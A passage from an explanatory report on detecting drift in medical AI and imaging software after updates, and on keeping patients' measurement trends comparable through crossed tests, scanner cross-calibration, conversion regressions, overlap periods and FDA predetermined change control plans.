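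The 5% chance of at least one false alarm applies to one chart over the length of this study. If a hospital kept the same limits for ten times as many X-rays, that chance would rise to around 40%.

The charts are also insensitive to small shifts. With an expected rate of 10%, the total tends to climb only if the program starts reporting the finding in more than about 14% of patients. Such a chart would probably have missed Transpara's update in Norway, which raised the share of examinations with the highest score from 10.2% to 10.7%.

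Luis and colleagues also monitored the images themselves. A neural network described each X-ray with a list of numbers, and the team calculated how far each list lay from the average. They flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays and found real image-quality problems in 90% of those. The number of flags is a poor measure of drift, because the method sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the distances in the same data, so it would flag a little under 10% of X-rays in almost any collection. To detect a new scanner, a hospital would have to set a fixed threshold using images from the old one.

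Users' reactions are a less reliable signal. At the second site, doctors reviewed the programs' output in ten sessions over three months, and the share they accepted rose from about 70% to over 80%, again without an update. They may have learned when to trust the programs or become less critical of them. Either way, their acceptance could hide a decline in the quality of the output.

Checks on whole distributions can also miss changes. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) monitored a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 at four American centres. They correlated each centre's score distribution with a reference distribution and suggested an alert when the correlation is low. The overall correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, which they took as a sign that the program was working as expected.

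Suppose scores 1 to 10 normally go to 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2% of examinations, respectively. If an update doubles the share of 10s to 4% and lowers the share of 1s to 28%, the correlation between the two distributions is still 0.997. The clinic would have twice as many women in the most suspicious group, but the check would not flag the change. Tracking the share of scores above each cut-off separately would catch it.

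Monitoring of this kind can detect a large change within days. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) includes a chart of a program's output for scans from a single machine. Each week, software calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The machine received a software update in week 6, and the divergence crossed its limit in week 7. Staff paused the program while engineers corrected the preprocessing, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10.

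Counting how often a program runs can also reveal a change. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly number of runs of a program that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero. Cook and colleagues found that technologists had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the hospital's software no longer recognised the images and stopped sending them to the program. A count of runs detects this within a week, while a CUSUM on the program's results would receive no data.

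### Telling a version shift from population drift

An alarm on live results shows that the average has moved, but the patients may have changed instead of the instrument. A crossed test can separate the two. The hospital takes one group of scans from before the alarm and another from after it, and runs both groups through both versions of the software. For a clinic that measures brain volume, the averages in millilitres might be:

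| | Earlier scans | Later scans |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,200 | 1,170 |
| New version | 1,188 | 1,158 |

The clinic's reported average fell by 42 millilitres, from 1,200 to 1,158. The earlier scans measure 12 millilitres lower on the new software version, and the software must account for that difference because the scans are the same. On the old version, the later scans measure 30 millilitres lower than the earlier ones. If the scanner stayed the same, that difference comes from the patients, who may be older or more severely ill.

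The two results differ in certainty. Thirty scans are enough to estimate the software's effect because both versions processed each scan. Estimating the patients' effect means comparing different people, whose brain volumes might have a standard deviation of 120 millilitres. With 350 scans in each group, the standard error is about 9 millilitres, so a difference of 30 millilitres is convincing. With 30 scans in each group, the standard error would be about 31 millilitres, and the same difference would be very weak evidence.

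The fourth figure checks whether the update shifted both sets of scans by the same amount. If the later scans had measured 1,146 millilitres on the new version instead of 1,158, the update would have lowered them by 24 millilitres and the earlier scans by only 12. The shift would then depend on the kind of patient, and the clinic could not describe it with a single number.

A clinic needs both the old version and the old scans for this test. FreeSurfer's users can install an earlier release, but a cloud provider may have withdrawn its old model. In that case, the clinic can still run earlier scans through the new version and compare the output with the results on file. It has to assume that later scans would have shifted by the same amount, because it cannot check. Even this shorter test is impossible if the data are lost. Luis and colleagues could not analyse the programs' output at their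 second site because the platform had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days.

Without a crossed test, people sometimes use a comparison group. In Grampian, they used the radiologists' recall rate, which had stayed steady. The comparison was less clear for Google's mammography program. Its makers chose a cut-off using images from 2016, but when two services ran the unchanged model on new examinations in 2023, it flagged more women than intended, 11.3% at one and 12.3% at the other. The study found that the change affected human readers too, which suggests a difference in the women. But in the stored images, the recall rate was 10.9% for a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% for an older one, so new equipment could also have contributed. Nobody had imaged the same women on both machines, so the two causes cannot be separated.

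Other hospitals can also serve as the comparison. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* describes the Assess-AI registry, which records imaging equipment, protocols and software versions and compares each site's results with national figures and with those of similar hospitals. If ten hospitals install a release in March and their readings all jump, while readings at hospitals on the old release stay level, the release is the likely cause. The comparison fails when a cloud provider updates every customer on the same night. The registry is also young, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counts four fully connected health systems.

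### Gradual rollouts and simultaneous changes

Updates that arrive in stages are harder to detect in an overall average. Suppose the hospital with 50 patients a day has four scanners and upgrades only one. The 2% shift affects a quarter of the patients, so the average moves by 0.5%, and the CUSUM described above would take about 130 days to signal. A separate chart for the upgraded scanner would detect the shift in about 25 days, even though that scanner receives only 12 or 13 patients a day. In Grampian, separate figures for each machine also helped show the cause.

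Cloud providers sometimes send a small share of requests to a new version before switching completely. If one request in ten goes to the new version at random, a run of 30 stored scans has a 96% chance of sending at least one scan to it. But the average difference would be only about 0.2%, which is easy to dismiss. If the software normally repeats its results exactly, a few changed results among many identical ones are a clear sign of a partial rollout.

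A hospital that compares each month's average only with the previous month's can miss drift that builds up over repeated small updates, so it should also compare each average with results from the first version.

Two simultaneous changes are the hardest case for any single check. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and its analysis software over the same weekend, and the scanner raises readings by 2% while the software lowers them by 2%. The live average does not move, so the CUSUM raises no alarm. The stored scans show only the software's 2% drop, and if staff corrected patients' readings by that amount, they would introduce an error. To find both shifts, the hospital would have to scan volunteers on both scanners and process all the images with both software versions.

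## Carrying a record across a version change

After an update shifts a hospital's readings, doctors still want to compare new readings with years of old ones. The hospital may be able to keep the old version running, rerun old scans on the new version, convert the old readings, take new baselines or correct for the shift in a statistical model. Some of these options depend on things the update replaces, such as the old software or scanner, so the hospital should choose before it switches.

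### Keeping the old version

The simplest way to continue a trend is to keep measuring it with the version that started it. *Bringing AI to the clinic* (Leiner, Bennink and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform at the University Medical Center in Utrecht that allows this. The platform stores each program in a container, together with its libraries and configuration files, and adds a new release as a separate container without overwriting the old one. When a patient returns for a yearly scan, the hospital can run both the current release and the one that measured last year's scan.

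Suppose last year's scan measured 1,200 millilitres on the old release, and this year's scan measures 1,194 on the old release and 1,182 on the new one. Of the apparent 18-millilitre loss, 6 millilitres are a change in the patient and 12 come from the update.

Leiner and colleagues do not expect a hospital to run every version on every scan, which would soon become expensive. If a maker issues two releases a year, the hospital would have twenty after a decade, and each may need a licence and someone who can tell when it fails. An old container also keeps its old libraries, with security holes that newer releases have closed. The hospital can isolate the container from the rest of its network, but the maker may refuse to support it. If the program runs on the maker's servers, the hospital needs a contract that keeps the old release available.

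Patients should not have to go without a better version to keep a trend smooth. In the Cleveland study of calcium scores, only the new version recognised stents. A hospital can use the new version for today's decision and the old one only for the trend. Doctors then see two results for one scan, sometimes on different sides of a cut-off, so each result needs a clear label.

Old software does not help if the scanner changes, as the mammography upgrade in Grampian showed.

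### Running stored data again

If the hospital kept its scans, it can rerun them all with the new version, so every point on a patient's trend comes from the same software. This works even after an order change, or when the shift differs between groups of patients. The computing is manageable. At ten minutes a scan, 5,000 patients with four scans each would take one computer about 139 days, or twenty computers about a week.

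If the reconstruction software changed, the hospital needs the scanner's original signals, which take up far more space than images. For scans of the eye's small blood vessels, Avitabile and colleagues advise keeping raw data and software versions where possible. They also warn that manual corrections may not be reproducible years later. If a technician redrew a faulty outline in 2021, reprocessing the scan may bring the fault back.

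Reprocessing scans cannot remove differences in how they were acquired. In *Recommendations to Optimize the Use of Volumetric MRI in Huntington's Disease*, Kinnunen, Mullin and colleagues (2021) examined the settings of the basic brain scan in two large studies of the disease. PREDICT-HD, with 32 sites, used 385 variants of the scan, and 59% of its participants were scanned with more than one. TRACK-HD and its follow-up study had only four sites and 14 variants, but 45% of participants were still scanned with more than one.

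The hospital should also keep the original readings. Doctors chose treatments based on them, and a later reader who sees only the recalculated readings may not understand those choices.

### Measuring the same patients on both scanners

When a scanner changes, linking old readings to new ones requires measuring the same people on both machines. Clinics that measure bone density have detailed rules for this. They use dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose X-ray scan, to diagnose osteoporosis and follow its treatment. Bone density changes slowly, and differences between scanners can exceed a year's biological change, according to *Cross-Calibration of GE Healthcare Lunar Prodigy and iDXA Dual-Energy X-Ray Densitometers*. The paper describes a Finnish study of bone loss that began in 1989 and has used four scanners from one maker.

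The International Society for Clinical Densitometry (ISCD) sets out what a clinic should do in ISCD's *Official Positions* (2023).

| Change | What the clinic measures | What it does with the result |
|---|---|---|
| New part, or a replacement scanner of the same model | A phantom, ten times before and ten times after | Calls the maker if the averages differ by more than 1% |
| Additional scanner of the same model | A phantom on both scanners on 20 different days | Calls the maker if the averages differ by more than 0.5% |
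| Replacement with a different technology | 30 patients, once on the old scanner and twice on the new one, within 60 days | Calculates a conversion and a smallest detectable change between scanners |
| Additional scanner with a different technology | 30 patients, twice on each scanner, within 60 days | Does the same, then checks both scanners often with a phantom |

A phantom is enough to compare the old and new scanners only when the technology stays the same. Otherwise the clinic needs to scan patients who represent its own population and repeat the calculation for each part of the skeleton it monitors. Scanning 30 people twice is also one of the two designs that ISCD accepts for measuring a scanner's repeatability, so the second scan on the new machine can serve for both the comparison and the repeatability measurement. Clinics must measure their own repeatability rather than rely on the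 manufacturer's figure. For the lower spine, a technologist whose smallest detectable change exceeds 5.3% needs retraining.

Each measurement needs a separate check because a scanner change can affect some measurements and not others. In 2012 the Canadian province of Manitoba replaced its bone scanners, and 108 patients had scans on both the old and the new model. *Trabecular Bone Score (TBS) Cross-Calibration for GE Prodigy and iDXA Scanners* reports excellent agreement for spine density, but not for the trabecular bone score, which other software calculates from the texture of the same spine images. The line fitted to the two sets of scores had a slope of 0.73, so a decline of 0.10 on the old scanner corresponds to only 0.073 on the new one. *Cross-Calibration of iDXA and pQCT Scanners at Rural and Urban Research Sites*, a study from The Gambia, found no difference between scanners at the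 hip and spine but did find differences in whole-body bone, muscle and fat, which conversion equations removed.

### Fitting a conversion

The usual first step is a Bland–Altman analysis. For each person measured on both versions, the analyst subtracts the old reading from the new one and plots the difference against the average of the two. The limits of agreement are

average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

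Suppose a new brain-volume program reads 1.0% lower on average than the old one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.07%. The limits of agreement are then −3.1% and +1.1%, and the differences for about 95% of unchanged patients will fall between them. If the points on the plot of differences scatter evenly around a level line, subtracting the average difference is a reasonable correction. If the points slope, the shift depends on the size of the reading, and the analyst needs a regression line.

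Ordinary regression is a poor choice because it assumes the old readings contain no noise. Suppose patients' true scores have a variance of 100 and each version adds noise with a variance of 25. Even if the two versions use the same scale, ordinary regression gives a slope of 100/125, or 0.8, which would make the new version appear to compress the scale.

Deming regression allows for noise in both readings:

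slope = [v − λu + √((v − λu)² + 4λc²)] ÷ 2c.

Here u is the variance of the old readings, v is the variance of the new ones and c is their covariance. The analyst uses repeat measurements to estimate λ, the new version's noise variance divided by the old version's. In the example, u and v are both 125, c is 100 and λ is 1, which gives the correct slope of 1.

Passing–Bablok regression draws a line through every pair of patients and takes the median of the slopes, with a small adjustment for steeply falling lines. It does not need λ, and a few odd results hardly change the median. Both methods assume a linear relation.

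*Serum levels of bone turnover markers including calculation of Z-scores* describes how a Dutch laboratory used Passing–Bablok regression when it changed its tests for two substances that bone releases into the blood. For one, the slope was 0.99 and the confidence intervals included a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the laboratory kept its old reference values. For the other, osteocalcin, the slope was 1.29, and the laboratory used a 29% correction. A slope interval that includes 1 is reassuring only if it is narrow, because with very few samples the interval would be so wide that it would nearly always include 1.

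Conversion adds its own error to every comparison across the update. Suppose each reading has noise of 0.5% and the conversion misses a patient's true value on the new scale by a typical 0.8%. The smallest difference that noise is unlikely to produce becomes

1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.1%,

compared with 1.4% within one version. A patient with multiple sclerosis who loses 0.5 to 1.35% of brain volume a year would reach the lower limit in one to three years and the higher one in one and a half to four.

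If most of the 0.8% comes from real differences in how the update affects individuals, measuring more people does little to reduce it. A larger sample does improve the estimate of the average shift, which matters in large trials. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.2% with 30 people to 0.06% with 300.

### When a conversion fails

A formula cannot undo a change in the order of patients' results, which can happen between two blood tests for the same tumour marker. Tumour markers are proteins whose level in the blood rises and falls with the amount of tumour. CAP Today (2024), a magazine for pathologists, explains that the tests use antibodies, which bind to different forms of a protein depending on the maker. Some tests for the hormone hCG detect only the intact molecule, while others also detect fragments. Two patients with the same result on one test can therefore have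 different results on another, depending on how much of their hCG is in fragments.

Even a line that looks almost perfect can mislead. In a study published in 2014, Rutledge, Pond and colleagues compared two makers' tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which doctors use to monitor prostate cancer. Passing–Bablok regression gave

new result = 1.04 × old result − 0.02.

This equation converts a PSA of 10 micrograms per litre to 10.4, a rise of 4%, but converts a PSA of 0.10 to 0.084, a fall of 16%. Individual results also scattered around the line. Only 52% of them agreed by one criterion, although 95% of those between 3.3 and 19 micrograms per litre agreed by another. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that a laboratory changing PSA tests has to report results from both, perhaps only within certain ranges.

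Correcting results by a single percentage can fail even when a maker only recalibrates a test. Parkview's *CA 27.29 Change due to calibration adjustment*, a notice from an American laboratory, warned doctors in 2024 that results for one breast-cancer marker might rise by 5 to 10% on average, but by more than 20% below 38 units per millilitre. If the laboratory had divided every new result by 1.075, the midpoint of the average range, a stable patient whose reading went from 30 to 36 would still have shown a false rise of 12%.

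In *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade*, Potvin, Khademi and colleagues call a correction factor for brain scans "hazardous". They scanned three healthy men before and after three Canadian sites upgraded their Siemens Trio scanners to the Prisma. After the upgrade, the measured volumes of some cortical regions were up to 6.4% higher, mainly in the frontal lobes, while that of the right cerebellar cortex was lower. In Minnesota, the same upgrade had increased the measured volume of the cerebellum, perhaps because the coil also changed, whereas two of the three Canadian sites used a 32-channel coil both before and after. A correction factor from one hospital could therefore further distort another hospital's trend.

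The Canadian team attribute the problem to highly non-linear effects, but three volunteers are too few to establish the shape of the relation. They suggest instead treating the shift as a threshold and distrusting any smaller change. This reduces the risk of mistaking the shift for a real change, but it also discards real changes smaller than the shift. A region with a 6.4% shift would need more than three years to cross the threshold at the 1.9% yearly loss they cite for Alzheimer's disease.

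### Overlap and new baselines

Some laboratories avoid conversion by reporting both the old and new results for each patient during a transition period. According to CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists recommends this for tumour markers because it gives every patient a new baseline. *Serum CA549 in primary breast cancer* had already suggested in 1994 that laboratories run two breast-cancer markers side by side until the new one had a baseline.

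Caution is needed because different tests for the same marker can give very different results. A comparison cited in CAP Today found that the highest-reading test for CA 125, an ovarian-cancer marker, gave results 99% higher than the lowest-reading test. For CA 19-9, another tumour marker, the difference was 549%. A woman whose CA 125 is stable at 20 could get a result of about 40 after a change of test, above the level of 35 that studies have linked with a poor prognosis.

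Overlapping readings let doctors measure a patient's total change without knowing the shift:

total change = (old reading at the overlap − first old reading) + (latest new reading − new reading at the overlap).

One patient's brain measured 1,200 and then 1,194 millilitres on the old release, and the new release measured the second scan at 1,182. If the new release gives 1,173 a year later, the total change is −6 on the old release plus −9 on the new one, or −15 millilitres. The 12-millilitre shift between releases doesn't affect the total, because each change is measured within a single release. This holds even if the shift varies between patients, provided it stays the same for this one.

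The calculation uses four readings, so it has more noise. If each reading comes from a separate scan with noise of 0.5%, the smallest detectable change over the whole period is about 2.0%, hardly better than with the conversion. But if only the software changed, both releases can measure the same scan at the overlap. Noise from the patient's position or hydration then affects both readings equally and cancels, and the smallest detectable change can fall towards 1.4%.

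Avitabile and colleagues recommend overlapping examinations over an equation derived only from group data when an eye clinic changes equipment. Their August 2026 review calls for an overlap period or a formal bridging study after any material change in camera, scanner, segmentation software, preprocessing or model. Until one of these is done, doctors should not assume that a patient's earlier trend is comparable with later readings. The review does not specify how long the overlap should last or how many patients are needed.

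Laboratories have chosen very different lengths for the overlap between old and new tests. Synnovis' *Dual reporting of tumour markers* (2023) describes a changeover at two London hospitals, Guy's and St Thomas'. The laboratory planned to report both results for at least six months. It did so for three markers from November 2022 until the end of June 2023, and continued after that for hCG. In the United States, Premier Health's *Tumor Markers Method Conversion and Re-Baseline Period* (2023) announced a two-month overlap for five markers, at no extra charge to patients. A patient who has a blood test every six months could miss a two-month overlap. The overlap should last at least as long as the usual interval between tests, or the laboratory should call in the patients who would miss it.

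TriCore, another American laboratory, provided an estimate instead. When it changed its test for the marker CA 15-3 in November 2021, it added a comment to each new result giving the estimated value on the old test, according to its *Changes to Cancer Antigen 15-3 and Cancer Antigen 27.29 Testing* (2021). This method covers every patient, but the estimate has all the weaknesses of a conversion.

If there was no overlap, the clinic can still re-baseline by measuring later changes from the first new reading. ISCD requires this when a clinic has replaced a bone scanner without cross-calibration, and allows no numerical comparison with the old machine. The clinic then can't measure any change between the last old reading and the first new one. A woman last scanned two years ago, for example, may have lost 3% of her bone density since then without the clinic detecting it.

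Re-baselining also resets the measured change to zero. If the smallest detectable change is 1.4%, a loss of 0.5% of brain volume a year will take nearly three more years to detect. If the maker releases an update every year and the clinic re-baselines each time, the loss will never be detected. Averaging two scans at the new baseline lowers the limit only to 1.2%, but it protects the later trend against one bad scan.

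Anyone reading a result needs to know that the baseline has changed. Laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists must tell doctors who made the test and warn that results from different makers may not be comparable. Sturgeon, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Biochemical Tumor Marker Testing*, likewise recommend that reports name the method and show a patient's successive results together. For bone scans, a draft American quality measure, *DXA Measurement Specs* (2026), counts only repeat scans from the same system or a cross-calibrated one. Under this measure, the report should give the clinic's smallest detectable change and state whether the patient's change exceeds it.

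### Adjusting for the version statistically

Researchers who have only the final readings often add the version to their statistical model:

reading = person's own level + b × time + c × version + noise.

Here b is the real yearly change and c is the shift, with the version counted as 0 for old and 1 for new. Suppose everyone has one scan on the old version and another on the new one a year later. Time and version both go from 0 to 1 for every participant, so the study can estimate only the sum b + c, however many people it includes. An average loss of 1.5% could be a real loss of 0.5% with a shift of 1.0%, or a real loss of 1.5% with no shift.

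Staggered switching solves it. In this example, participants really lose 0.5% a year and the new version reads 1.0% lower:

| Group | Observed change in year 1 | Observed change in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches during year 1 | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Switches during year 2 | −0.5% | −1.5% |

The groups differ by 1.0 point in each year, and this difference is the shift. This assumes that both groups deteriorate at the same rate, so the study should choose at random who switches first.

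If everyone switches scanners in year 1, a third scan helps only a little. If participants appear to lose 1.5% in the first year and 0.5% in the second, the difference could come from a shift in the measurements caused by the new scanner, or from a drug that slowed the disease from the second year.

ComBat, which researchers have used to combine brain scans from different sites and FreeSurfer releases, also corrects the spread of the readings:

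adjusted reading = expected value + (reading − expected value − γ) ÷ δ.

The expected value is the prediction for a person of that age, sex and diagnosis. γ is the version's average shift and δ is its spread relative to the other versions. For example, with an expected volume of 1,200 millilitres, a reading of 1,170, a γ of −12 and a δ of 1.2, the adjusted reading is 1,185. With many brain regions and few people, the estimates of γ and δ for each region are unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards the average across regions.

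Ordinary ComBat treats two scans of one person as if they came from two people. Its longitudinal form makes better use of repeat scans by adding each person's own level to the expected value. Without further assumptions about how people age, neither form can separate ageing from an update that reached everyone on the same date. ComBat also cannot restore the old ranking after an update changes people's order, because it applies the same shift and stretch to everyone measured on a version. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to the new scanner and the model does not include how ill they are, ComBat will mistake part of the effect of their illness for a scanner effect and remove it.

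Scanning volunteers on both versions within a few days measures c directly, because almost no time passes between the scans. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest such scans for trials in Huntington's disease when a site cannot avoid an upgrade. They also want sites to warn the central imaging laboratory in advance, and the study database to record every scanner change so that statisticians can account for it. A shift measured in healthy volunteers may still be wrong for patients, as may have happened with the 3.4-point correction in Basel.

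### Bridge studies in educational testing

A pupil who has sat the old test has practised for the new one, so testing agencies run bridge studies, in which one random group takes the old test and another takes the new test in the same season. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their scores comes from the test. The agency can then match the two scales by percentile. If a tenth of pupils score above 620 on the old test and a tenth score above 580 on the new one, it treats 580 on the new test as equivalent to 620 on the old.

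Agencies can also repeat some old questions in the new test. If pupils do as well as before on the shared questions but their total scores fall, the new test is probably harder. This check fails if teachers have prepared their pupils for the old questions.

Comparing different people requires far larger samples than measuring the same people twice. In the brain-volume example, 30 patients measured on both versions gave the average shift with a standard error of 0.2%. If brain volume varies between people with a standard deviation of 10%, two random groups would need 5,000 people each to match that precision. A bridge study can keep a national average comparable over the years, but it cannot show how an individual pupil would have scored on the other test. A hospital would need to compare separate groups only if it could not measure anybody twice.

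### A common reference dataset

Errors build up when each version is linked only to the one before it. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2%, the standard error after nine updates is 0.6%. Comparing every version with the same fixed standard avoids this buildup.

Kinnunen and colleagues propose such a standard for Huntington's disease. Specialists would first agree on the boundaries of the caudate and putamen, two structures deep in the brain that the disease shrinks early. Trained raters would then trace them by hand on a public set of scans from different sites, scanner makers and stages of the disease. Developers would measure how well a program's outlines overlap the traced ones, fit a regression between the two sets of volumes, calculate the bias and its variability, and check that repeated runs agree.

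Hand tracing varies too much between sessions to serve as a standard for small changes over time. The proposal therefore includes pairs of baseline and follow-up scans and one openly available reference program, whose measurements of change other programs would have to reproduce. The group does not endorse any particular program, and the numerical pass marks still have to be set.

With such a dataset, a trial could check a new release before adopting it, and two trials that used different programs could relate their results to each other. But because the images would be public, nobody could stop makers from training on them.

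### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on which link changed and what the clinic still has.

| Situation | Best remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software changed and the clinic kept the scans | Rerun all scans on the new version | Hand corrections may be lost |
| Only the software changed, old scans are missing, but the old version still runs | Run both versions on each patient's next scan | Old software needs support until everyone has returned |
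| The scanner will change | Measure patients on both scanners before the old one goes | Extra visits and, for X-ray scans, extra radiation |
| The old version is gone and nobody has overlapping readings | Take a new baseline | Change during the gap stays unknown |
| A research study has participants who switched on different dates | Adjust for the version statistically | Groups must deteriorate at similar rates |

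When a scanner changes, the clinic also has to decide whether to scan all patients on both machines or only a sample. Thirty patients are enough for a conversion if the differences between scanners vary only slightly more than repeat readings on one scanner. In the brain-volume example, the differences between versions had a standard deviation of 1.07%, compared with 0.71% for repeat readings. The extra variation is acceptable for a patient who has already lost 5%, but not for one whose treatment depends on a loss of 1.5%. The clinic could use the conversion for most patients and invite those close to a treatment decision for a scan on both machines.

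## Predetermined change control plans in the United States

A hospital can compare measurements from before and after an update more easily if the manufacturer has already measured how much the update shifts the readings. The FDA reviews some updates to medical devices before their release. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to seek permission for these updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan lists future changes and the tests that each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application.

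### Why an update may need a new application

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, a fuller review. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device that have no predicate. The FDA generally requires another submission when a manufacturer later changes a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For 510(k) devices, this applies to changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and to major changes in intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

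Retraining a model can easily cross that threshold, so a manufacturer that retrained every year might have to apply every year. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after its release, notes that models on the market are generally locked. Locking a model prevents retraining from disrupting a patient's trend, but it also leaves the model's errors uncorrected.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, a notification if the device does not work as the plan intended, and performance requirements for each change.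 *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, explains that the section covers all kinds of device and that plans are optional.

The FDA published its guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The edition it reissued in August 2025 recommends the same three-part plan. A law firm's summary of the reissue, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describes a flowchart, six example scenarios and a rule on predicates that also match the 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

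### The three parts of a plan

The first part of a plan describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from new scanners, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

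The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, shown here with entries for an imaginary program that measures brain volume.

| Component | What the manufacturer describes | Entry for the brain-volume program |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new data, determine the right answers and keep test data separate | Experts outline the brain on 300 test scans from hospitals that supplied no training scans |
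| Retraining | What may change and what triggers retraining | The weights may change but the architecture may not; retraining starts after 2,000 new scans |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | The average error must not exceed the original version's, overall or for any make of scanner |
| Update procedures | How it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device | Hospitals receive new instructions and a version history |

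The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. It compares the device after each change with the device before any changes. For example, retraining the brain-volume program on scans from memory clinics could make it less accurate for young people with multiple sclerosis. The assessment would cite the test in the protocol that could reveal this.

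### A brain-volume program from retraining to release

Suppose the FDA has cleared version 1 of the program together with this plan. Two years later, the manufacturer has collected 2,000 new scans, which triggers retraining. Its engineers train version 2 without access to the 300 test scans, because a model tuned to the test scans would appear more accurate than it is.

The manufacturer then tests version 2 on those 300 scans. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. At the first update these are the same, but at the fourth the manufacturer would compare version 5 with versions 1 and 4. The comparison with version 1 limits the drift that a series of small losses could cause, but only while the plan is in force. If the manufacturer later obtains a new authorisation for a modified device, it has to establish a plan for that device,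 and the reference point presumably moves to the newer version.

Version 1 read 1.0% too high on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 1.0%. Version 2 reads 0.6% too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.8%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average error size fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, so version 2 passes. If it had failed, the manufacturer would have had to record the failure and withhold the update. It could have repeated the test only after showing that the cause lay outside the plan, such as a batch of damaged files.

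The manufacturer now updates the labelling, informs hospitals, files the test results in its own quality records and releases version 2. It does not need to send the results to the FDA first. If it had departed from the protocol, for example by replacing the experts' outlines with outlines from another program, it would probably have needed a new application. Selling a device after an unauthorised departure from the plan can lead to seizure or an injunction. If the engineers found that version 2 could predict dementia, the manufacturer would also need a new application to advertise this, because the plan did not include that use.

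The process has worked as intended, and version 2 is more accurate. But its readings are 1.6% lower on average. A patient whose brain volume is stable at 1,200 millilitres would measure about 1,212 on version 1 and 1,193 on version 2. If the smallest detectable change is 1.4%, more than half of stable patients would appear to have lost brain tissue.

The manufacturer could have found this without collecting more data. Both versions had processed the same 300 scans, so it only had to subtract one set of readings from the other. That many scans would give the average shift to within about 0.2 percentage points. The plan does not require this subtraction, because the pass mark applies to the error of each version and not to the difference between them.

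### What users learn about an update

According to the FDA, manufacturers should state in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. They should not describe improvements that the installed version does not yet have. A device that must carry a unique device identifier also needs a new one for each new version or model. A hospital can use the identifier to tell versions apart only if it stores the identifier with each reading, and that field is optional in DICOM.

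A neurologist cannot tell from any of this how much an update will change the measurements of an unchanged brain. The guidance says manufacturers should communicate updates partly so that users interpret changed outputs correctly, but it does not specify what information users need to do that.

Only an appendix of example questions covers comparing one patient's results across versions. In the December 2024 edition, question 4.c.4 is about how users will see version information when they review the device's outputs. With a version number beside each volume, the neurologist could at least see that two readings came from different software versions.

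Question 4.c.9 asks whether the manufacturer will rerun available patient data on the updated model and give patients and users the new results. It also asks whether the manufacturer plans to tell them when an update changes a patient's results by a clinically meaningful amount. For the brain-volume program, a good answer would be to reprocess each patient's stored scans, show the old and new series of readings, and report the average shift.

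According to the appendix, its questions are not exhaustive and some will not apply to every device. A manufacturer could answer question 4.c.9 by saying it will not rerun old data. It could also decide that a 1.6% shift is not clinically meaningful, since few doctors would treat a patient differently because one reading was 1,193 millilitres instead of 1,212. But the same shift matters when measuring a trend, because it exceeds a typical year's loss in multiple sclerosis.

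### New scanners, local versions and rollback

A plan can cover changes to more than the model. The FDA also lists new makes, models or versions of the equipment that supplies the images, as well as updated operating systems and cloud infrastructure. Any of these can change a measurement, as earlier comparisons of scanners and computers showed.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions and quantifies, among other things, how their area changes over time. The manufacturer tested it with one camera and has a plan for adding others that meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two smartphones without a new application after tests show performance statistically equivalent to the original camera's. It would need a new application to add a thermographic camera, which the plan did not mention.

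The example does not include photographing the same lesion with the old and new cameras. Suppose the software measures lengths 2% too short with the old camera and 2% too long with the new one. Both could meet the same accuracy limit, but a stable mole would appear to grow by about 8% in area when the patient's doctor switched to a phone with the new camera.

A plan also does not cover every scanner change. If the maker of a scanner that the brain-volume program already accepts upgrades its reconstruction software, the program's readings may change even though the program's manufacturer has changed nothing. The hospital has to detect this itself unless the scanner's maker warns it.

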